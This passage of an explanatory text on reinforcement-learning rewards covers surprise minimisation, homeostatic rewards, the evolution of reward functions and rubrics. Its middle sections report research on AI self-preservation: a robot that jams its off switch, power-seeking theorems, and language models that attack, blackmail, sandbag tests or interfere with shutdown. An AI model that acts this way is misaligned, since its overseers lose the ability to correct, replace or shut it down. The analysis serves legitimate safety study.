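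Berseth and colleagues chose environments where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. Their results show that rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise can teach it useful skills when failure coincides with disorder. In a game where success looks more chaotic than failure, the same reward would discourage the agent from succeeding.

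People still influence the goal by choosing what the agent observes and how the model represents it. Berseth and colleagues also set a goal directly by putting a picture of a Tetris board into the record before play began. The picture served as a set point, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it.

When states are discrete, SMiRL's reward, log p, is never positive. Like other negative rewards, it can favour an early death unless the run continues afterwards or death carries a penalty.

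### The dark room

The *dark-room problem* is the question of why organisms, if they minimise surprise, don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. SMiRL faces this problem in practice. Suppose the weather outside gives the orchard robot ten equally likely views, each with a reward of log 0.1 = −2.3. In a shed, the robot always sees the same wall and its reward soon approaches 0, so it earns more by staying there.

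Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues observed this behaviour in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In a maze where nothing else moved, a surprise-minimising agent stood still, while a surprise-maximising one explored and found the goal. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser caught them because each catch removed a source of change, while the maximiser left them alone.

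Two earlier methods, from 2021 and 2022, alternated between seeking and avoiding surprise on a fixed schedule. Hugessen and colleagues instead let a bandit algorithm choose the direction for each episode. It favours the direction that makes the agent's experience differ most from that of an agent acting at random, whether by making it more or less varied. The combined agent explored the maze, caught most of the butterflies in the large field and survived in Tetris. However, the method selects for what the agent can control, which may not be what people want it to do. In a small field, where even random movement caught most of the butterflies, the agent learned to avoid them. In games such as Space Invaders, its choice of direction had little to do with the score.

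Defenders of the free energy principle instead answer that surprise depends on a model that includes the organism's built-in expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the example of an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. A person in a dark room gets hungry, which conflicts with the expectation of being fed. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that people don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, although a bat might. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark say that some of these expectations are innate and held with great confidence, so the organism acts to make them true instead of giving them up.

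This explains why a hungry animal leaves the room, but only by moving the goal into the animal's expectations. An organism that always expects to be well fed has a set point for food, and somebody or something still had to choose it. SMiRL starts each episode with an empty record, so it has no such expectation unless a designer adds one. Adding the battery level to the robot's observations wouldn't be enough. The falling charge would be surprising for a while, but once the battery was flat, a reading of zero would be completely predictable.

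Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that minimising prediction error over the long term naturally leads to curiosity, because an organism that explores now can predict better later. Sun and Firestone (2020), whose article restarted the debate, doubt that this explains everything people do, such as riding rollercoasters, reading poetry and sometimes seeking surprise for the thrill of it. The philosopher Klein partly agrees with them, writing that they have shown that such theories arguably lack a satisfying account of motivation.

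### Why stability is not a reason to keep learning

Once an agent can hold its internal state at the set point, it has nothing more to gain, because its drive is zero and the best possible return from there is also zero. New knowledge is then useful only if it prevents a later deviation. For example, finding a second source of water is useful if the first might dry up, but an agent that learns purely from experience has no reason to prepare for a drought it has never seen. Schmidgall and Hays's populations stopped improving for a similar reason once every organism could survive indefinitely.

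Unmet needs give an agent some reason to explore. Yoshida and colleagues describe an agent that has found water and must keep returning to it while looking for food. They consider novelty rewards a useful addition to homeostatic rewards, and Keramati and Gutkin list novelty among the rewards that their theory can't yet explain. The agents in the continuous-time simulations explored because their designers made them take random actions.

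Berseth and colleagues measured the effect of adding a novelty bonus, which rewards visits to rarely seen states, to SMiRL. In a maze with pursuing enemies, SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the safe room. With the bonus, it found the room and learned to accept more surprise while searching for the doors in return for much less afterwards. The bonus also helped the humanoid stay on a moving treadmill for longer. It didn't help at the cliff edge or on the pedestal, where the humanoid had already learned to keep its balance without it.

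## Self-preservation that was never rewarded

Survival bonuses, set points and rewards for familiar states all put staying alive, in some form, into the reward function. But an agent may also protect itself when its reward depends only on its work, because it can't work once it is switched off. Survival is then an *instrumental* goal, a means to something else, rather than a *final* goal, which the agent would pursue for its own sake. The two kinds of goal can produce the same behaviour for a long time, but the behaviour differs once the work runs out or a better worker arrives.

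### The price of switching off a delivery robot

Suppose the orchard robot now carries crates to the barn. It gets +1 per delivery, makes one delivery per step and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so an endless run of deliveries has a return of 10. The owner comes to switch it off permanently. If the robot allows this, its return is 0. If it spends two steps jamming the switch and then goes back to delivering, its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Jamming the switch has the higher return, even though the robot gets no reward for staying on.

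Now suppose the designer adds +1 for every step on which the robot is running.

| | Return with deliveries only | Return with +1 per step for running |
|---|---|---|
| During the harvest, allow shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| During the harvest, jam the switch | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| After the last harvest, allow shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| After the last harvest, jam the switch | 0 | 10 |

The designer could reward the robot for allowing shutdown, but the bonus raises the reward needed from 8.1 to 18.1. The difference matters even more after the last harvest, when a robot without the bonus has nothing to lose by shutting down, so even the smallest penalty for jamming the switch makes shutdown the better choice. A robot with the bonus would still lose 10, even if it is no longer useful.

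Negative rewards reverse the incentive to avoid shutdown, as they do with death, so the goal is an agent that neither avoids nor seeks shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one that tests for this behavior.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how far this reasoning extends beyond particular rewards such as deliveries. To see how their proof works in a simplified case, suppose the robot can settle permanently in the barn, in the shed, at the dock or in the "off" state. Each state gives its own reward at every step, so the reward for being off need not be 0. The robot discounts future rewards so little that only its long-run average reward matters.

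Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states where the agent can settle in 24 ways, and the "off" state gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With 99 other states to settle in, being off is best in only 1% of assignments. "Most reward functions" here means that, whatever the rewards are, most ways of reshuffling them among the states favour staying on.

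Turner and colleagues also define an agent's *power* in a state s as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return available from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't influence. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other place has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. With ten places to choose from, the power is 10/11.

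The shutdown result applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy for its long-run average reward. Shutdown must be irreversible, and there must be at least two other states in which the agent could stay. A separate theorem covers agents that discount the future, but its condition is harder to satisfy because the options after one action must include a copy of the options after another. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

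Designers don't choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad (2026) presses this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent maximises its own rewards, so the reshuffled versions are weak evidence of what it will do. Thorstad's counterexample replaces the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or the number of states in a model is a poor guide to an agent's choices.

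This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting reward functions. But it doesn't help with the delivery robot, because that robot's incentive comes from one particular reward, for delivering crates, and there are none to deliver in Dreamland.

Another objection is that training rarely produces an optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with the weaker condition that changing a parameter such as the reward can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. Many decision procedures satisfy this condition, including some that are far from optimal.

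*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers a trained agent that can be shut down in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting would not have changed any of its training rewards. Training therefore can't rule out goals that favour staying on, but this doesn't show that training tends to produce them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but notes that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than another. The idea is more predictive when an agent could gain nearly absolute power.

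### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A robot that learns only from experience learns nothing about its off switch until somebody uses it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how repeated interruptions affect what such a system learns. In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot gets 0. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, even though its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

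An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Another of their examples, adapted to the orchard, shows why some learning rules have this property. The robot earns a reward of 0.9 a step for picking from the near trees or 1 a step for working in the far field, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, the near trees are worth 1.8 and the far field 2. But the owner sometimes takes control in the far field and drives the robot home, which earns it a reward of 0.

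Q-learning updates its estimates with the value of the best next action. *Sarsa*, a close relative, uses the action that the robot actually takes next. Continuing to pick in the far field is worth 2, while going home is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. After an interruption, the two rules therefore learn different values for the trip to the far field:

- Q-learning moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.
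- Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

If the owner interrupts half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 available at the near trees. The robot therefore learns to avoid the far field, where the owner interrupts it. With Q-learning, it keeps going there. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the owner forced on it.

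They left open whether every learning method has such a fix. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradients among the methods that aren't safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes helps. This matters for language models because some are trained with policy gradient methods such as GRPO.

The guarantee for Q-learning also requires that the interruption override the agent's own choice of action. The interruption can't happen every time during learning, or the agent would never explore what lies beyond it. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which excludes permanent shutdown. If the owner scraps the robot, Q-learning records a future return of 0, as it did for a dead battery. So safe interruptibility can make a robot indifferent to pauses, but the delivery robot still has a reason to jam the switch.

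### Language models in a starving world

Language models have learned from much human writing about staying alive, so they might protect themselves without being rewarded for it. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for food. On a 30 × 30 grid, moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and a food source gave 50. Agents died when their energy ran out. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

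In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The researchers then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

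All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

In another test, an agent was prompted to collect treasure within 20 steps and warned that the only route crossed deadly poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in 33.3% of trials, down from 100% when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

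Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts" learned from human text. Because GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game, they argue that its earlier attacks weren't just strategic play. But role-play could also explain this result. Each agent was prompted for its "thoughts and feelings", and a model may continue a familiar story about starvation until it is told the story is a game. Agents may also have refused to cross the poison because dying on the way would keep them from collecting the treasure. The models that always complied got only about half as far as they did on the safe path.

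### Models facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in crisis scenarios, including one in which an agent finds company emails about a plan to replace it. Some models responded with blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts these tests as weak evidence of self-preservation. A harmful action was the only option that preserved the agent's goal, so the tests may have measured problem-solving. Some models also reasoned about the organisation's interests instead of their own.

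In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent decisions instead. They gave 23 models 1,000 choices between an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement. Each model made every choice twice, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of choices in which a model recommended keeping the installed system when it played that system, but recommended switching when it played the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

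Small changes in wording had large effects on two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
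| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

A model playing a loyal advocate for whichever system it represents would also have a high rate, without any stake in its own future. A control partly answers this objection. When the models judged the same choices from an outsider's position, their answers were closer to those they gave as the replacement than to those they gave as the installed system. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from the role under threat, although a model could still be acting out how a threatened system would behave. A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly any competitor, including some that had performed worse.

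In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do as well as what they recommend. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent with software tools to make a decision that affects the agent itself, such as accepting shutdown or handing its work to a successor. Across 6,944 runs with 15 models, agents resisted in 26.4%, and in 70% of those cases the person never got the outcome they needed. Resistance rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The broad definition of resistance includes giving a delegated decision back to the person, which can be reasonable and accounts for 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases.

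Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it resisted and the needed outcome did not happen fell from 24% to 12%. Cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, but cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which it cited the task fell to about 6%, while those in which it cited its own fate hardly changed.

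An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so comparisons between matched scenarios are more informative. Some suggest that the agent is acting out of concern for its own fate. On a short knowledge test, agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. Other comparisons suggest concern for the task or for other people. A coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a budget cut in 64% of runs when it threatened an ordinary tool, compared with 51% when it threatened the agent itself.

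Task completion best explains the apparent self-preservation in at least one well-known case. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown while they still had work to finish. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in that test and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The model stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. A wider study by Schlatter and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that stronger instructions reduced sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it.

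Results also depend on how strongly a test pressures the model. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models under threats such as shutdown in 1,000 cases and reported that risky behaviour was common. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) used realistic tasks with little prompting towards misconduct and found that rule-breaking was rare. Making a forbidden shortcut more useful for the task increased rule-breaking more than adding a threat to the agent's existence did.

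Models might also behave differently because they recognise a test. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%. The gap was much larger in the Anthropic tests, where Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it described the scenario as real, but in only 6.5% when it called the scenario a test.

### What a survival reward would change

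Most of these experiments tested models that nobody had deliberately trained to survive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers did train to treat its continued operation as worth preserving, using example answers instead of rewards. One answer to "Are you alive?" says that the model isn't biologically alive, then explains that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

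Each example was a single exchange, but the model later argued for its own continuation in conversations of up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement or migration. The effect was strongest when the examples gave the model a personal stake. In one conversation, a model acting as a university help-desk assistant argued clearly for its own preservation, but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Imitating text can therefore produce self-preserving arguments without a survival reward, though this experiment doesn't show how far such a model would act on them.

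A survival reward would make some of the remedies above less effective. If an agent resists shutdown only to protect its work, its owner can finish the work, back up the notes or arrange a competent successor. Suppose a faster robot could make two deliveries a step, and the designer credits the old robot with the value of those deliveries when it shuts down. Shutdown is then worth 20 and jamming the switch is still worth 8.1, so the old robot allows the shutdown. If it also gets +2 for each step it runs, jamming is worth 28.1. The old robot then jams the switch, and the orchard gets half as many crates as the faster robot would deliver.

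A designer who mainly wants a robot to avoid accidents can penalise damage directly without rewarding running time. The delivery robot would still have its original incentive to jam the switch. Orseau and Armstrong mention an earlier proposal by Armstrong to compensate an agent with extra reward when it is interrupted. For permanent shutdown, the compensation would have to match the rewards the robot expects to lose. If it is too small, the robot gains by jamming the switch, and if it is too large, the robot gains by getting itself switched off. A survival bonus increases the compensation the designer has to estimate and keeps it above zero after the work is done.

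## Where reward functions come from

A reward for deliveries unintentionally gave the orchard robot a reason to jam its off switch. Anyone who writes a reward function has to foresee such effects. People wrote most of the reward functions described so far, from +1 for an apple to the set point for a battery. Animals' rewards evolved without a designer. Sugar, for example, tastes good because animals that liked it left more offspring. Researchers have copied this arrangement by using a search, an evolving population or a language model to choose what an agent gets rewarded for.

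### Fitness for the lifetime, reward for the step

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two measures that are easy to confuse. An outer process scores an agent's whole lifetime by its fitness, while the agent itself learns only from its reward at each step. The two need not match, and the agent never has to know its fitness. The outer process searches for a good reward function as follows:

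1. It picks a candidate reward function.
2. It puts an untrained agent into an environment drawn at random from some set.
3. The agent spends its life learning from the candidate reward function.
4. The outer process scores that life by its fitness, then repeats the test in other environments.
5. Once it has tested every candidate, it keeps the one with the highest average fitness.

In symbols, the search looks for

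r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h)

where h is the history of a life spent learning from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. For the orchard robot, F might be the number of crates in the barn at the end of the season, while r could depend on anything the robot senses, such as its battery level.

One candidate reward function rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises. The search includes this candidate, so the best reward function can't do worse than this one, and the experiments show how much better it can do.

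### An agent that has to drink before it can eat

Singh and colleagues built a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The food and water locations vary between environments but stay fixed for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Each meal satisfies the agent for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep walking between the two corners.

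The agents used Q-learning. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although the fitness function ignores water. Many reward functions outperformed the best one based on fitness alone, and all of those that did penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size. When not being thirsty was too rewarding, agents drank often but didn't eat enough.

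A thirst penalty can help because drinking then improves the agent's reward immediately. If the agent is rewarded only for eating, it has to learn the value of water indirectly, as Q-learning passes the value of food back along the route one step at a time.

The small negative rewards for hunger probably help too. The agent's estimates for all actions start close to 0. A negative reward lowers the estimate for the action taken, so untried actions look better and the agent tries them. A reward of 0 for hunger doesn't encourage exploration in this way, and agents whose only nonzero reward was for eating did very poorly. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore affect how quickly an agent learns, even in an endless run.

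The search and the agent therefore learn different things. Agents need to drink in every environment, so the reward function can encourage drinking from birth, but each agent has to learn where the water is because its location varies.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

With unlimited time and a suitable learning method, an agent rewarded only for fitness would eventually find the fittest policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that other rewards make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or incomplete information.

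One of their agents is a bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see the new worm until it gets there. It plans as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it expects to find food where it has eaten before. The best reward function they found was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

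where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action that it took one step ago adds nothing, and one it hasn't taken for 100 steps adds about 0.98.

| What the bird is rewarded for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and actions it has not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The bonus for neglected actions kept a bird searching throughout its life, despite its faulty model.

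In another experiment, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than in other situations, so agents opened boxes for 10,000 steps before any food appeared and were ready when it did. Designers sometimes use *shaping rewards*, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Their effect fades as the agent learns, so a shaping reward for opening boxes might have stopped influencing the agent before the food appeared.

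A reward that differs from fitness can misdirect agents when the world changes. If thirsty agents became able to eat, the thirst penalty would still send them on unnecessary trips to the water. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that evolution slowly aligns reward with fitness, but other agents' evolution keeps changing what counts as fit. They drop the outer search, which takes a lot of computation, and directly reward each agent for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies in its relatives. In two simple worlds, their agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that only a simulation can provide this reward, which comes from outside the agent.

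### Reward schedules that change during training

The outer process can also set how rewards change as an agent learns. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) added three bonuses to a sparse task reward: one for causing any change, one for reaching rarely visited states and one for being close to the goal. Evolutionary algorithms set each bonus's weight at five points in training. They scored each schedule of weights only by how well the trained agent did the task.

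In a maze with a key and a locked door, the best evolved schedule gave an average return of 0.744, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. In a second maze, the best evolved schedule scored 0.902, compared with 0.871 for the task reward alone. However, two of the four algorithms found schedules that averaged 0.266 in the second maze, and agents trained with those schedules earned nothing in seven of ten runs.

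The search tested each schedule in a single training run, always with the same random seed, so it could easily favour a schedule that happened to suit that seed. In the second maze, the search never improved on its first batch of schedules, so evolution contributed little to Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's gains there.

### Inheriting a sense of what is good

All these searches need someone to write down a fitness function. In 1991, Ackley and Littman did without one in an experiment that Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Agents moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life. An action network chose the agent's moves, and learning adjusted it after each step using

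reward = rating of the current situation − rating of the previous situation

This has the same form as the fall in drive that rewarded Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic agents, but here inheritance and mutation set the ratings. Fitness resulted from agents reproducing when they gathered enough energy and dying when they starved or met a predator.

Populations with both evolution and learning lasted only slightly longer on average before going extinct than those with learning alone. Populations with evolution alone died out much sooner.

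The inherited ratings also became less important over time. In early generations, the genes that made food attractive stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for the agents' initial behaviour varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman argued that agents had at first needed the rating to learn to approach food, but their descendants approached it from birth, so selection for the rating weakened. Such a population might struggle if the world changed and it had to learn about food again.

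### Parents that revise their children's rewards

Mutation and selection change rewards slowly. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) presents RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), a method in which parents also adjust rewards from their own experience. The preprint (Bailey, 2024) describes tests in a simulated world where creatures called Ents eat plants, mate and live for up to about 200 seconds. The Ents share a policy that can keep learning throughout an experiment.

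An Ent's reward has seven parts: food, offspring, pain and changes in four kinds of "currency", one of which is coins. Each part has a coefficient θ that determines how much it counts. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with the total reward it should expect from each part by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its own totals with these expectations:

- If it has earned more than expected from a part, its child inherits a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation.
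- If it has earned less, its child inherits a slightly lower coefficient and a lower expectation.

The coefficient for pain never changes, which gives the others a fixed point of comparison. If a mother expected 3 points from coins by its age but has earned 5, its child will get slightly more reward for each coin. On its own, this rule would strengthen any habit. But Ents with harmful habits tend to have fewer children, so their adjustments spread less.

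Bailey tested this with coins that gave a reward of 0.3 but no food or other benefit, and took time and energy to collect. With a fixed policy, populations survived when up to 30 coins fell every 10 seconds, but always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the rate steadily from 10, at two different speeds.

| What could change | Outcome as coins became more common |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only genes | Died out |
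| Policy, with or without genes | Lasted about 50% longer, then died out |
| Policy and rewards | Survived both increases |
| Policy, rewards and genes | Survived the slower increase, died out in the faster one |

Learning alone failed because the Ents kept getting better at earning a harmful reward. Even under the original rewards, they could have earned more by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but they died out before discovering this. With RULE, the coin coefficient fell towards zero. Ents still picked up nearby coins but didn't leave food to get them, and the population survived more than 250 coins every 10 seconds.

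The method also worked when the objects had direct effects. When coins supplied energy and helped Ents reproduce, the coefficient for coins rose to its maximum of 1 and the coefficient for eating fell. When coins were poisonous, the coin coefficient dropped nearly to zero. In another test, the Ents had never seen coins, and the coin coefficient started at 0.001. It stayed near zero when coins were useless but reached 1 when they were beneficial.

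The collapse with changing genes shows that combining several kinds of adaptation can fail. Bailey suggests that harmful gene changes shrank the population before its rewards could adjust. But in the slower test, the same combination produced the largest population, with small, short-lived Ents that collected nearly every coin.

Once the experiments began, nobody restarted a population that died out. This is closer to open-ended autonomy than ordinary training in episodes. Before the experiments, however, Bailey found suitable starting rewards for the Ents by trial and error, then trained the first policy in a world that was reset after each extinction.

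### Reward functions written by language models

RULE adjusts a fixed list of rewards, while *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind researchers, writes new ones. It keeps a population of pairs, each with a reward function, written as a short computer program, and a policy trained on it. The system trains a policy for each new reward function, then scores every policy under every reward function in the population.

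A pair survives if its policy scores higher on its own reward function than every other policy does, and also beats random actions. Suppose the orchard robot has three such pairs:

| Policy | Apples picked | Distance driven | Time near the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick apples | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Trained to drive far | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Trained to stay near the dock | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Random actions | 1 | 3 | 3 |

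The rule keeps the apple-picking and dock pairs but drops the driving pair, because the apple-picking policy drives farther than the policy trained to drive. The rule therefore removes reward functions that are too hard to learn in the time available, or whose task another policy already does better.

A language model called the Planner then examines the scores and decides how many new reward functions to create, which survivors to base them on and what to change. If the policies have become too similar, it is instructed to try something radically different. A second model, the Mutator, writes the programs.

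Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions. One varied the surviving reward functions without a Planner, and the other wrote each new reward function independently. They measured diversity by how differently the policies scored across the population's reward functions. The final diversity was 0.38 for Habitats, 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 for independent writing. However, they measured each method's diversity on the reward functions it had written, so the scores don't share a common scale.

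The researchers made a fairer comparison on ten card tasks that they had fixed before evolution began. They froze 15 policies from each method and trained a controller to choose which one acts at each step. They then compared each controller with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes per task, counting a tie as half a win. After 10,000 episodes, the controller's win rate was 61.7% with Habitats policies, 53.3% with policies from the version without a Planner, and 46.7% with policies from independent writing.

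The 15 policies were clearly reusable, but the Planner's advantage was less than one task in ten. After 5,000 episodes, the version without it was slightly ahead, at 48.3% against 46.7%. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to evolve the policies. Training 15 policies takes 300,000 episodes, not counting discarded policies, so the method saves effort only if people reuse the policies on many tasks.

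Some of the evolved games also resembled the test tasks. Both involved, for example, arranging cards in ascending order and making "sandwich" patterns. Such games are useful preparation, but they don't show that the policies would help with a very different task.

The experiments covered only four small simulated environments: the card game, a pole balanced on a cart, a hopping robot and a running "cheetah". Each method was run three times per environment, and results varied widely between runs. Bolouri and colleagues say these limits rule out any claim of unlimited open-ended evolution.

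### Rewards for work with no checkable answer

A program can easily measure a robot's speed, but not whether an essay is persuasive. One solution is to learn the reward function from people's choices. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A *preference model* then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, commonly using

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

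If A and B have equal scores, the preference model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The policy then trains with the score as its reward. Developers have used this method to teach language models to follow instructions. But Bolouri and colleagues note that people's judgements are subjective and expensive to collect at scale, and that a policy can learn to exploit the preference model's errors.

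Another solution is a *rubric*, a written list of requirements that a language model checks one by one. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a 124-billion-parameter model to build interactive web applications. An application received

- 0 if its format or code was invalid
- 0.1 if the code was valid but would fail when run
- 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) otherwise, where P is the total penalty for unmet requirements, capped just below 1.

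For example, an application with two faults that carry penalties of 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This lets the learner distinguish a nearly complete application from one that barely works.

The checker also identifies the code that probably caused each fault. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the method can therefore give tokens different weights. When an attempt scores below its group's average, the tokens directly linked to a fault count three times as much as unrelated ones. When an attempt scores above average, the faulty parts get slightly less reinforcement than the rest.

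The trained model passed 41.25% of tests on MiniAppBench, a collection of web application tasks, up from 26.85% when it had only imitated examples. Rubrics can thus extend reinforcement learning to tasks with many acceptable answers. However, someone still has to list what matters. The rubrics here covered what each application should do, and a rubric that doesn't require a clear layout gives the checker no basis for rewarding one.

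### What is left for the designer

These methods mostly move the designer's choice from the reward function to an outer criterion, which can be much easier to choose. Few people would have guessed that the penalty for thirst should be exactly 0.04 per step, but anyone can decide to count meals. The orchard's owner could likewise count crates at the end of the season, even though that count comes too rarely to train a robot directly.

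Finding a reward function by testing candidates takes many lifetimes. Testing 3,240 reward functions for 75,000 steps each takes 243 million steps, even with only one lifetime per function. A real robot that took one step a second would need almost eight years. Many of those lifetimes would also go badly, and someone would have to bear the consequences.

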